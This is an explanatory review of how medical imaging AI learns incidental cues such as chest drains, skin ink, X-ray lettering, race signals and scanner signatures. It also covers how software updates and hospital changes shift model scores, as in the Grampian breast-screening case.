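The sensitivity is 0.83 on a test set in which 80% of cases have drains. It falls to 0.57 in an emergency department, where most patients arrive untreated and perhaps 5% of cases have a drain.

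Even on the test set, the sensitivity of 0.83 was less useful than it looked. Of every 100 pneumothoraces there, the model finds 83, but 72 of those are in patients who already have a drain. It finds only 11 of the 20 in untreated patients. In the emergency department it misses about 43 of every 100, and nearly all of those are in untreated patients.

Rudolph and colleagues ran a similar test on real patients. They applied CheXNet to 563 upright chest X-rays from the Munich emergency unit, all without tubes or other foreign material. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719, compared with 0.889 in the original CheXNet paper. Three trainee radiologists reading the same images together reached 0.964, and three trainee doctors from other specialties reached 0.837.

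The move to a new hospital does not by itself explain the fall, because for some other diseases the same model did better on the emergency patients than in its original publication. Its AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.897 for fluid around the lung and from 0.768 to 0.876 for pneumonia. The comparison with the trainees somewhat favours the humans, because the correct answers came from senior radiologists reading the same X-rays, so a pneumothorax that no human could see on the film would not have counted as a miss for anyone. That could hardly account for a difference of 0.25 between the model and the trainees.

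### Prototypes and newer models

Rueckel and colleagues, some of whom worked for the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers, found the same weakness to different degrees in the company's internal prototypes, which they tested on X-rays from the Munich hospital. One prototype had an AUC of 0.767 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.601 for those without. A later version reached 0.892 and 0.831, and for pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm the drain no longer made a statistically significant difference. Annotators had outlined the pneumothorax in every positive training image for the later version, but in only about half of those for the earlier one. The later version was also trained on images from more hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement, but the result shows that a model can depend much less on the drain.

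Many newer models learn by matching images with text, usually radiologists' reports, an approach called CLIP. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on pneumothorax cases with and without drains. They used a score that combines positive predictive value and sensitivity, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when there was a drain. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of 0.45 for pneumothorax on a separate collection, so it had no evident skill at the task that a drain could improve.

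The results for one of these models, MedCLIP, look more reassuring than they should because they hide much of the effect of drains. Pedersen and colleagues kept its image network frozen and trained 17 small classifiers, called probes, on the output of successive layers. The last probe had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. Each AUC compares patients who have a pneumothorax only with patients who don't but have the same drain status, so any bonus for having a drain is the same for both patients in every pair.

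The probes gave some indirect evidence of a shortcut. The classifiers' confidence stayed low through the first 13 of the network's 16 blocks, then rose sharply in patients with a pneumothorax. In earlier experiments by other researchers, a small artificial cue such as a red square also raised confidence in the later layers, while noise spread over the whole image raised it in earlier ones. This is weak evidence about drains because signs of the disease could also emerge late, and confidence also rose in patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain.

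Poor drain labels make both CLIP studies harder to interpret. People had labelled the drains only in pneumothorax images, so Sourget and colleagues trained a detector on those and used it to label the rest, and Pedersen and colleagues reused its labels. The detector reported drains in 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax. In Munich, where people did the labelling, the figure was 13%. Some difference between hospitals is likely, but such a large one suggests many false detections. The detector also missed drains. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images themselves and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Such errors mix images with and without drains, which would tend to make any difference between the two groups look smaller.

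Kina and Petersen (2026) designed a more direct test in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They built training sets in which 75% of the images with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of those without a pneumothorax had none. They tested the models on images that followed this pattern and on images that reversed it, with drains only in patients without a pneumothorax. Two of the models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, are foundation models, large pretrained networks that developers adapt to many tasks. The researchers kept these frozen and trained only a small classifier on top.

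| Model | Training collection | AUC, pattern followed | AUC, pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet-121 | SIIM-ACR | 0.991 | 0.496 |
| MedSigLIP | CheXpert | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedImageInsight | CheXpert | 0.898 | 0.642 |

An AUC of 0.226 is far worse than guessing. In about 77% of pairs, the network gave a higher score to the patient with a drain and no pneumothorax than to the patient with an untreated pneumothorax. The foundation models did better on the reversed images, but their AUCs still fell by about 0.26 to 0.33. The network trained on CheXpert had still learned something about the disease, because recalibrating its scores separately for patients with and without drains raised its AUC on the reversed images to 0.73.

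The researchers skewed the training data so that the odds of a pneumothorax were nine times as high with a drain as without. This skew was not extreme. In the Munich X-rays, where the skew occurred naturally, the odds were 18 times as high. However, the test sets had only 100 images, and for CheXpert the researchers kept only images that an automatic drain detector classified with high confidence, which probably made the cue more obvious than usual. The experiment is good evidence that newer models can learn this shortcut, but it cannot show how strongly any particular product has learned it. All the drain results come from research models and internal prototypes, not from pneumothorax detectors on the market.

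### Ink on the skin

The evidence on skin ink does involve a marketed device. Doctors photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier with a light, and software can score the photographs for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Doctors also mark lesions with a violet surgical pen, often ones they intend to cut out. If they mark suspicious lesions more often than harmless ones, the ink will be more common in training photographs of melanomas.

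Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas), first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the marked photographs to show only the lesion. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

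| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than most of the drain results, because each mole appears in both sets of photographs, so differences between patients cannot explain why false alarms more than tripled. Heat maps also linked the false alarms to the ink. The researchers suggest that the network had seen too many marked melanomas in training. That is plausible, but they tested the finished network and did not measure how often ink appeared in its training images.

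The network raised 3 false alarms on the cropped photographs, compared with 17 on photographs that had never contained ink. Something else in the surrounding skin may have misled it, or it may have performed better after cropping because the lesion filled more of the frame. The improvement from cropping therefore doesn't isolate the ink's effect, unlike the comparison between the first two rows.

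The AUC fell by only 0.047 while specificity fell by 38 percentage points. Ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike, so it pushed many moles over the threshold but changed the ranking much less. In a clinic, however, doctors mark only some lesions. A marked mole could then score higher than an unmarked melanoma, and the ranking might worsen more than it did in an experiment where every lesion had ink or none did.

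The clearest harm is to people with harmless moles, who may have unnecessary surgery and wait anxiously for weeks. A network that associates ink with melanoma could also miss unmarked melanomas, but there is little sign of that here. The device found 22 of the 23 unmarked melanomas, although with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 79%.

A doctor who marks a lesion has usually seen something suspicious, so the ink could be useful evidence. But a doctor who then uses the device's result risks counting the same suspicion twice, as with the priority orders for hip X-rays.

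Ink may matter even among melanomas. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that distinguishes melanomas that have grown into deeper skin from those still confined to the surface layer. Its developers kept photographs with surgical markings. They considered the markings less of a problem than in the earlier work because every lesion in their collection was a melanoma that needed removal. They acknowledged, however, that doctors might outline thicker melanomas more often, in which case the ink would predict invasion.

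### Text markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Technicians place letters on an X-ray to show the left or right side of the body, and hospitals differ in the style and position of the lettering. The lettering became a cue for COVID-19 because images of infected patients were scarce in 2020, and developers sometimes took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the label perfectly.

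DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined what models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had learned. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, other teams had mostly published instructions for building a model and not the model itself, and two networks built from the same instructions can differ by chance. DeGrave and colleagues therefore built a network representative of dozens of published studies, along with hundreds of variants.

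The models did well on held-out images from the collections used for training. Their accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospitals, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked. The researchers also trained models on a collection from a single region, which they had expected to contain fewer misleading differences, but performance fell similarly on outside images.

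Performance can fall at a new hospital for several reasons, so the researchers also altered the images. They took pairs of X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, and swapped the written text between them. This changed the models' performance, which is direct evidence that they used the text. In another experiment, the researchers used image-generating networks to alter negative X-rays so that the models would classify them as positive, and positive ones so that the models would classify them as negative. This usually worked, so the networks must have changed features the models relied on.

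Heat maps identified some of these features, including side markers, arrows and the corners of the image. On some X-rays they also highlighted the lungs, so the models may have learned some real signs of disease alongside the shortcuts. Changing the data had a large effect on performance, while changing the network's design had little effect.

Erasing the text would not have made the data safe. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists. Its positive and negative images differed enough in both sharpness and contrast for a network to exploit either one. The same tests found no such difference in three collections curated by medical professionals. Text can also be a problem outside COVID-19. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report preliminary mammography results showing a similar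 drop in performance, with the label naming the view as the cue.

The patients at risk from these COVID-19 models are those at hospitals outside the training data. An infected patient could receive a low score because the lettering on the image resembled that of the negative collection, and a patient with a different lung disease could receive a high score because it resembled that of the positive collection. Few patients were probably exposed to this risk. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

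## Cues people cannot see, and the patient groups they fail

A doctor who knows about the drain shortcut can look for a drain, but some cues are invisible to people. The best-documented example is the patient's race, which networks can recognise from a scan even though radiologists generally assume that scans do not reveal it. Race becomes an incidental cue when a disease label is more common in one racial group than in another in the training data.

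### Recognising race in a scan

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category rather than a biological one. On chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on images from the training source and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from other hospitals. For chest CT scans it was 0.96, falling to 0.87 and 0.90 on two outside collections. It was 0.92 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

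The researchers then tried to explain this result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and the patient's recorded diseases with 0.61 at most. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Networks recognised race even in X-rays with no recorded disease, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95. Disease patterns may still contribute, because a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75.

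To find out where in the image the information lay, the researchers damaged the chest X-rays in various ways.

| Chest X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Resolution of 160 by 160 pixels or more | above 0.95 |
| Brightest areas clipped, to remove bone density | 0.960 (MIMIC-CXR), 0.945 (CheXpert) |
| Noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Regions highlighted by heat maps covered | 0.67 or more |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 |

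Performance was better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases one ninth of the image was almost as useful as the whole, so the cue could not have been a marker in one corner.

The researchers also trained networks on filtered images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. The networks could still recognise race after heavy filtering of either kind, even in some high-pass images so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

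Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment also recognised race, so differences between hospitals or scanners are unlikely to explain the result. These tests rule out any one obvious cue, though a combination of many weak ones remains possible. Nobody on the team could identify what the networks were detecting, so a hospital cannot crop race out of an X-ray as it could crop out surgical ink.

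This ability varies with the type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The researchers concluded that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differed between the groups.

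### Patients who receive a false all-clear

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to recognise race, so their results do not show what a network trained to detect disease does with that information. Other researchers had already found that disease models make more errors in some groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and all three combined, 707,626 images in total. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of X-rays with a recorded disease that the model classified as "no finding". If a hospital used such a model to sort its queue, the patients whose disease it missed would wait longest.

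In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection with data on race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and those with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In the NIH collection, by contrast, the rates were highest among men and patients over 80. That collection contained few patients that old, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying.

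Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, measured the gaps with the same kind of network. They set the threshold so that 20% of all patients with a disease received a false all-clear. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was 25% for Black patients, 19% for White patients and 17% for Asian patients. It was 21% for women and 19% for men. In CheXpert, it was 23% for Black patients and 20% for every other group.

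Gaps between age groups can be much larger. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that error rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Large-scale pretraining has not removed the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that the rate of false all-clears differed by around 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

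These gaps are easy to miss because AUC can be the same in every group. In Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR results, the AUC for "no finding" was 0.85 for both Black and White patients. The model ranked patients equally well within each group, but Black patients' scores for "no finding" were higher, so more of them crossed the shared threshold. As a result, more sick Black patients were wrongly labelled healthy, and fewer healthy ones were wrongly flagged as sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same trade-off in the groups with high underdiagnosis. They interpreted it as a systematic bias towards predicting "healthy", because a model that was only less accurate for those groups would make more errors of both kinds.

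### Encoding a characteristic and using it

Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that disease models use race to make diagnoses. They argued that recovering race from a model's representation cannot show that the model uses it, as their earlier tests on networks that had never seen an X-ray suggested, so they looked for dependence in other ways. When they trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, it became much better at recognising race than an ordinary disease network, but its disease performance hardly changed. The main patterns in its representation that separated the races also differed from those that separated sick patients from healthy ones. They acknowledged that their plots could miss weak links, and statistical tests did find some association between race and the models' outputs.

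Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the demographic characteristic, the training method and its settings. They measured how accurately the characteristic could be predicted from each model's representation and how unequal the model's errors were between groups. The two tended to rise together, with correlations of 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

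This is stronger evidence than finding that a single model encodes race, but it is still a correlation. A training setting could make a model both better at encoding age and worse at diagnosing older patients, without one causing the other. The distinction matters because the models in Brown and colleagues' experiments encoded age equally well whether or not they relied on it.

To show that a model uses a patient characteristic, researchers must change the characteristic, or its link to the disease, and see whether the diagnosis changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They took the representations from six pretrained networks, subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a given characteristic, and trained a new disease classifier on what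 remained. If a classifier trained on the original representations had benefited from the characteristic, the new one should do worse.

| Characteristic | AUC for detecting it | Average fall in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers depended most on a characteristic that was harder to detect than sex or race. The strength of a characteristic's association with the disease label explained about half of the variation in how much the classifiers depended on it. Removing race left the performance gap between racial groups almost unchanged (0.071 before, 0.070 after).

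These results are good evidence that the classifiers made little linear use of race. They do not rule out subtler use, because a more flexible network could still recover race from the altered representations with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also kept the pretrained networks frozen, whereas developers often retrain them for a specific product.

### Four causes of a gap

If a model treats groups unequally without using race or sex, the gap must have another source. Four well-known sources are shortcuts, too few training examples, worse labels and different disease patterns. Each needs a different fix, and more than one can be present at once.

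A shortcut can harm a group even when the cue has nothing to do with the group. Earlier researchers found that models detected pneumothorax unequally well in men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of both. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) suspected that chest drains, on which pneumothorax models often rely, were a cause. In the NIH collection, 49.5% of men with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. In CheXpert, the rates were almost equal among patients with a pneumothorax, but 23.0% of the men without one had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. A model that relies on drains should therefore miss more women in the NIH collection and raise more false alarms for men in CheXpert.

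Olesen and colleagues tested the idea on CheXpert. With the natural mix of drains, the model's AUC differed significantly between the sexes. When they gave the male and female test groups the same proportion of drains, the difference was no longer significant. Only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, and non-experts had supplied many of the labels in the study, so the test could have missed a small gap. Still, drains probably account for much of the difference. A model that could not detect sex could still have this gap, and removing information about sex from its representation would not close it.

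The same researchers searched for clusters of images that the model classified badly for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and found a second possible cue, the wires of heart monitors. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of the images sampled from the worst-classified cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with it, wires appeared in 50% of the images sampled from the worst cluster and 99% of those from the best. We would expect this pattern if the model took wires as a sign of the disease. The researchers suggested that wires might explain another gap between men and women, but did not test this by balancing the data for wires.

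The second cause, a shortage of examples, explains some gaps but not all of them. Models generally do better for a group that makes up more of the training data. However, women supplied 48% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and still had more false all-clears than men, and the smallest groups in Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' study did not always have the worst results. Having few examples also makes gaps harder to measure. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, wanted to test models on the same mix of diseases for each sex and age group. They had to leave out pneumonia because the NIH collection contained only five positive cases in men aged 80 or over.

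Less accurate labels are the hardest cause to detect, because the test set usually contains the same mistakes as the training set. Suppose two groups each contain 100 patients with a disease. Doctors recognise it in 90 patients in group A and 70 in group B, and record the rest as healthy. A model then finds 80% of the recognised cases and none of the others. Its sensitivity is 80% in both groups when measured against the doctors' records, but its true sensitivity is 72% in group A and 56% in group B.

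Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise this concern about their own data, since doctors are known to underdiagnose some of the same groups. The software that extracts labels from radiologists' reports may also make more mistakes for some groups than for others. Somebody has to recheck the diagnoses, ideally against evidence other than the original report, because collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

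Groups can also differ in their disease patterns. The Black patients in MIMIC-CXR were about five years younger than the White patients on average, and 38% of their X-rays had no finding, compared with 29%. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. The rate of false all-clears for Black patients fell from 25% to 21%, close to the 20% for White patients. This rate is calculated only among sick patients, so changing the number of healthy ones cannot by itself alter it, and matching on age probably accounts for most of the drop.

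Training data did not seem to cause this gap. A network trained on CheXpert had the same 25% rate for Black patients in MIMIC-CXR as one trained on MIMIC-CXR itself. But both datasets could share the same label errors, so this result does not rule out bias from the labels.

A gap explained in this way can still harm patients. The hospital treats its actual patients rather than a resampled set, and a quarter of its Black patients with a disease would still receive a false all-clear. Matching also does not explain every gap. In CheXpert, the model found 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients before matching, and the gap was still six percentage points afterwards, at 72% and 78%.

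### Why a correction can fail at the next hospital

Developers can try to equalise error rates during training. Some methods give more weight to the groups for which the model performs worst. Others add a second network, trained to predict the patient's group from the disease model's internal representation, and penalise the disease model when those predictions are accurate. Yang and colleagues found that these methods worked on new images from the same source as the training data. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, ordinary models missed the disease at rates that differed by 20 points between the youngest and oldest patients. The corrected models could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

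However, models with more equal error rates for "no finding" tended to have less equal calibration, so a given score meant a different probability of disease in different groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that setting a separate threshold for each group would require the hospital to know each patient's group, and that thresholds for small groups would be unreliable.

The improvements also did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five outside collections and examined 16 combinations of disease and demographic characteristic. In five of those combinations, models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. Overall AUC did carry over well, so a developer who checked only AUC at the new hospital could miss a change in fairness.

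The reason is that a correction balances the errors for one particular mix of patients, images and labels. A new hospital changes all of these, and the change may affect one group more than another. In symbols, with e for a group's error rate:

new gap = old gap + (change in e for group 1 − change in e for group 2)

In one example, a model trained on CheXpert, a dataset from one hospital, gave men and women false all-clears at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, from a second hospital, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, producing a gap of 3.2 points. Training had not corrected this model for sex, but a corrected model could develop a gap in the same way, because equal error rates at the first hospital do not determine how each group's rate will change at the second.

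Yang and colleagues found a better way to choose a model when data from the new hospital are unavailable. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, disease and demographic characteristic, the models that encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps between patient groups, on average, than those chosen for having the smallest gap on data from the original hospital. Demographic encoding may therefore be a useful warning sign of larger gaps at a new hospital.

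### Signatures of laboratories and scanners

Technical cues can be equally hard to see. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that laboratories stain with dyes and scan into digital images. Slight differences in dye, preparation or scanner can reveal which hospital an image came from. Many developers now build on pathology foundation models, so a weakness in one model can affect many products.

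*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PathoROB, a public benchmark that measures how strongly pathology foundation models respond to technical differences instead of biological ones. It covers 28 biological classes, such as types of tissue and cancer, from 34 medical centres. Its main measure, the robustness index, is based on which images a model represents as similar. In a robust model, the images most similar to one of a tumour should show other tumours, whichever centre they came from.

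An earlier version of the index divided the number of similar images from the same biological class by the number from the same centre. If 15 of an image's 25 closest matches shared its class and 20 shared its centre, the index would be 15/20, or 0.75. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), only one of ten models scored above 1, and only slightly. The study also found that when models built on these representations misclassified a cancer, the cause was specifically the image's resemblance to images of other classes from the same centre. This is better evidence that models use information about the centre than showing that the hospital can be identified from the representations.

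PathoROB uses a different scale, on which 1 appears to represent full robustness. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, the 20 models in the PathoROB study scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models with more training data tended to be more robust. Standardising stain colours and adjusting the representations, even together, did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres.

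analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes one consequence. A model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had supplied almost exclusively healthy samples. The hospital's low cancer rate had outweighed the visible tumour, as a low pneumonia rate could outweigh a hazy patch in the lungs.

Scanning the same tissue on several scanners can isolate the scanner's effect. Comparing medical centres cannot, because they also differ in their patients, surgery and staining. The dataset *SCORPION* (2025) contains 480 tissue regions from 48 slides, each digitised on five scanners, so a model's answers for one region should differ only because of the scanner. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used 323 specimens, each scanned on six devices, to measure how much predictions of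 a mutation in the cancer gene EGFR varied, and found that the choice of scanner affected the models.

Further training can reduce the problem. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised every tested model's PathoROB score by 0.048 to 0.366, and scores tended towards about 0.9. The models' ability to group images by biological class changed comparatively little. These scores measure the models' representations, so a hospital would still need to test the diagnoses a product makes from them on its own slides.

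## Hospital changes that alter an unchanged model's output

Several kinds of change at a hospital can add, remove or alter a cue after staff install a model. The table gives an invented example of each, in which the model has already learned the relevant shortcut, as some real models have with drains, ink and lettering.

| Event | Example | Effect on scores | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
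| New scanner | The emergency department gets the type of scanner used on the wards, where pneumonia is more common | Pneumonia scores rise in emergency patients | Doctors investigate more healthy patients |
| Software update on the scanner | Breast X-rays become slightly sharper | Cancer scores rise | More healthy women return for tests |
| Changed protocol | Staff X-ray everyone with portable machines to limit infection | Scores rise in patients who are only mildly ill | Mild cases move ahead of serious ones in the queue |
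| New marking habit | Nurses draw a ring around every mole before photographing it | Melanoma scores rise for harmless moles | More patients have unnecessary surgery |
| Different referral route | Patients with chest pain go for an X-ray before any treatment | Pneumothorax scores fall because there are no drains | Untreated patients wait longer |
| Installation at another hospital | The side markers look like those on the healthy training images | Scores fall in patients with the disease | Doctors send infected patients home |

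Scanner manufacturers, hospital engineers and department managers make these changes for their own reasons, and the AI's developer may never hear of them. The resulting settings vary widely. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 breast X-ray machines in the UK. It covered seven models, each running two to seven versions of its control software. Most of the Siemens machines used more than the manufacturer's standard dose of X-rays, some 50% more. A higher dose reduces noise in the image but requires a longer exposure, which makes blurring more likely. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI.

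### A software update in Scottish breast screening

The best-documented case comes from Grampian, in north-east Scotland, where researchers evaluated Mia, a commercial product from Kheiron Medical Technologies. Mia gives each set of mammograms (breast X-rays) a cancer score between 0 and 1. The researchers used mammograms from 55,916 past screening visits, so Mia's output did not affect anyone's care. All five of the region's mammography machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from Hologic and three other manufacturers, but had not evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

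At Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but the threshold was too low for these images. Kheiron used a sample of local cases with known outcomes to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938.

With that threshold in place, Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the machines, at a different time on each. Information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an update of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed. Its monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the update and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. The first human reader's monthly rate was between 3.8% and 6.9% before the update and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it.

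The update is a convincing explanation because the dates were staggered. A change in the women attending, or in the time of year, would probably have affected all the machines at once.

Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The table shows results for the 45,444 visits that it had not used to set the thresholds, which included 303 cancers found at screening.

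| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 52.1% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 95.2% |

In the UK, two people read each woman's mammograms and a third settles disagreements. If Mia had been one of the two readers, the update would have sent the images of many more healthy women to the third reader, and some of those women might have had unnecessary tests. The separate thresholds removed most of the false alarms, but with them Mia missed 21 cancers that it had flagged with the preset threshold.

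Nobody has established which change in the images raised the scores. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a barely visible change in sharpness. They identify the update as version 1.10.0.412, which also raised the dose for small breasts and offered a new way to display the breast's edge. But the version recorded in the Grampian images was 1.8, so those changes may not have been part of the update.

### How scores move past a fixed threshold

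An acquisition shift is a change in how a hospital makes its images, rather than in which patients it sees. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) showed how such a shift can invalidate a model's decision threshold while leaving its AUC intact. Some of the team worked for Kheiron.

Suppose a hospital could image the same 1,000 women before and after an update, and its model flags scores above 0.30. The numbers below are invented.

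| Women | With cancer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Before the update, the model flags 40 women and finds 8 of the 10 cancers. Afterwards it flags 300 women and finds all 10, but its specificity falls from 97% to 71%. The AUC is the same because the model still ranks the women in the same order. An update that lowered the scores would make the model miss more cancers instead.

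Roschewitz and colleagues correct the scores by matching ranks. They collect the model's scores on a reference set of images, for which the threshold is known to work, and on recent images from the changed machine. For each new score s, they find the share of recent images that score no higher, then look up the score with the same share in the reference set:

corrected score = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

Here F_new(s) is the share of recent images scoring s or less, and F_ref⁻¹ converts that share to a score on the reference scale. In the example, women who now score 0.35 rank the same as those who used to score 0.15, so the method changes 0.35 to 0.15 and the model no longer flags them. The method doesn't need confirmed diagnoses, which arrive long after the images.

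The researchers tested the method on their own network, with a threshold set on Hologic images. On images from an IMS Giotto machine, correction raised sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.295 to 0.651. On Siemens and GE machines, this score hardly changed, but the correction largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. Mammograms from about 250 women on the new machine were enough for the correction. When a simulated software update sharpened the images, the balance shifted abruptly. Refitting the correction each week to the previous two weeks' images quickly restored it.

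The correction preserves the order of the scores for a machine's images, so it cannot help if the model has become worse at ranking patients. It therefore suits a change that affects all of a machine's images in much the same way, but not a cue such as ink that appears on only some moles.

The method also assumes that the disease is about as common as before. Suppose the hospital in the example starts sending women with breast lumps to the same machine, and 100 of the next 1,000 women have cancer. Rank matching would still flag only 40 women, so it would miss at least 60 cancers. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to identify which kind of shift has occurred.

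### Cue failures, poor images and changes in prevalence

A jump in a model's alarms could also mean that the images have become worse or that more patients have the disease. Images degraded by patient movement or too low a dose, for example, contain less information about the disease. Human readers would usually do worse on them too, and changing the model's threshold can't restore the lost detail. In Grampian, the first reader's sensitivity went from 85.4% before the update to 87.9% after it, and specificity went from 95.1% to 95.6%, so poor images are an unlikely explanation.

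A change in prevalence affects how many patients a model flags even if each patient's score stays the same. With p for the share of patients who have the disease:

share flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The lowest monthly recall rate after the update was 23.8%. Given Mia's sensitivity of 91.4% and specificity of 87.6%, about 14% of the women would need to have cancer to produce that rate. The real figure was about 1%, so prevalence cannot explain the jump. However, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* found, across 30 medical classification tasks, that ignoring a change in prevalence can badly damage both calibration and the choice of threshold.

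The appearance of the images is therefore the likely cause in Grampian, but this does not prove that Mia relied on an incidental cue. Sharpness would be an incidental cue if sharper images had been more likely to show cancer in Mia's training data. This could happen if the machines that made sharper images also supplied more of the cancers. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* describes Hologic's images as emphasising sharp features the most and Siemens's the least. But sharpening could also make normal tissue look more like cancer to a model that had learned no correlation between sharpness and cancer.

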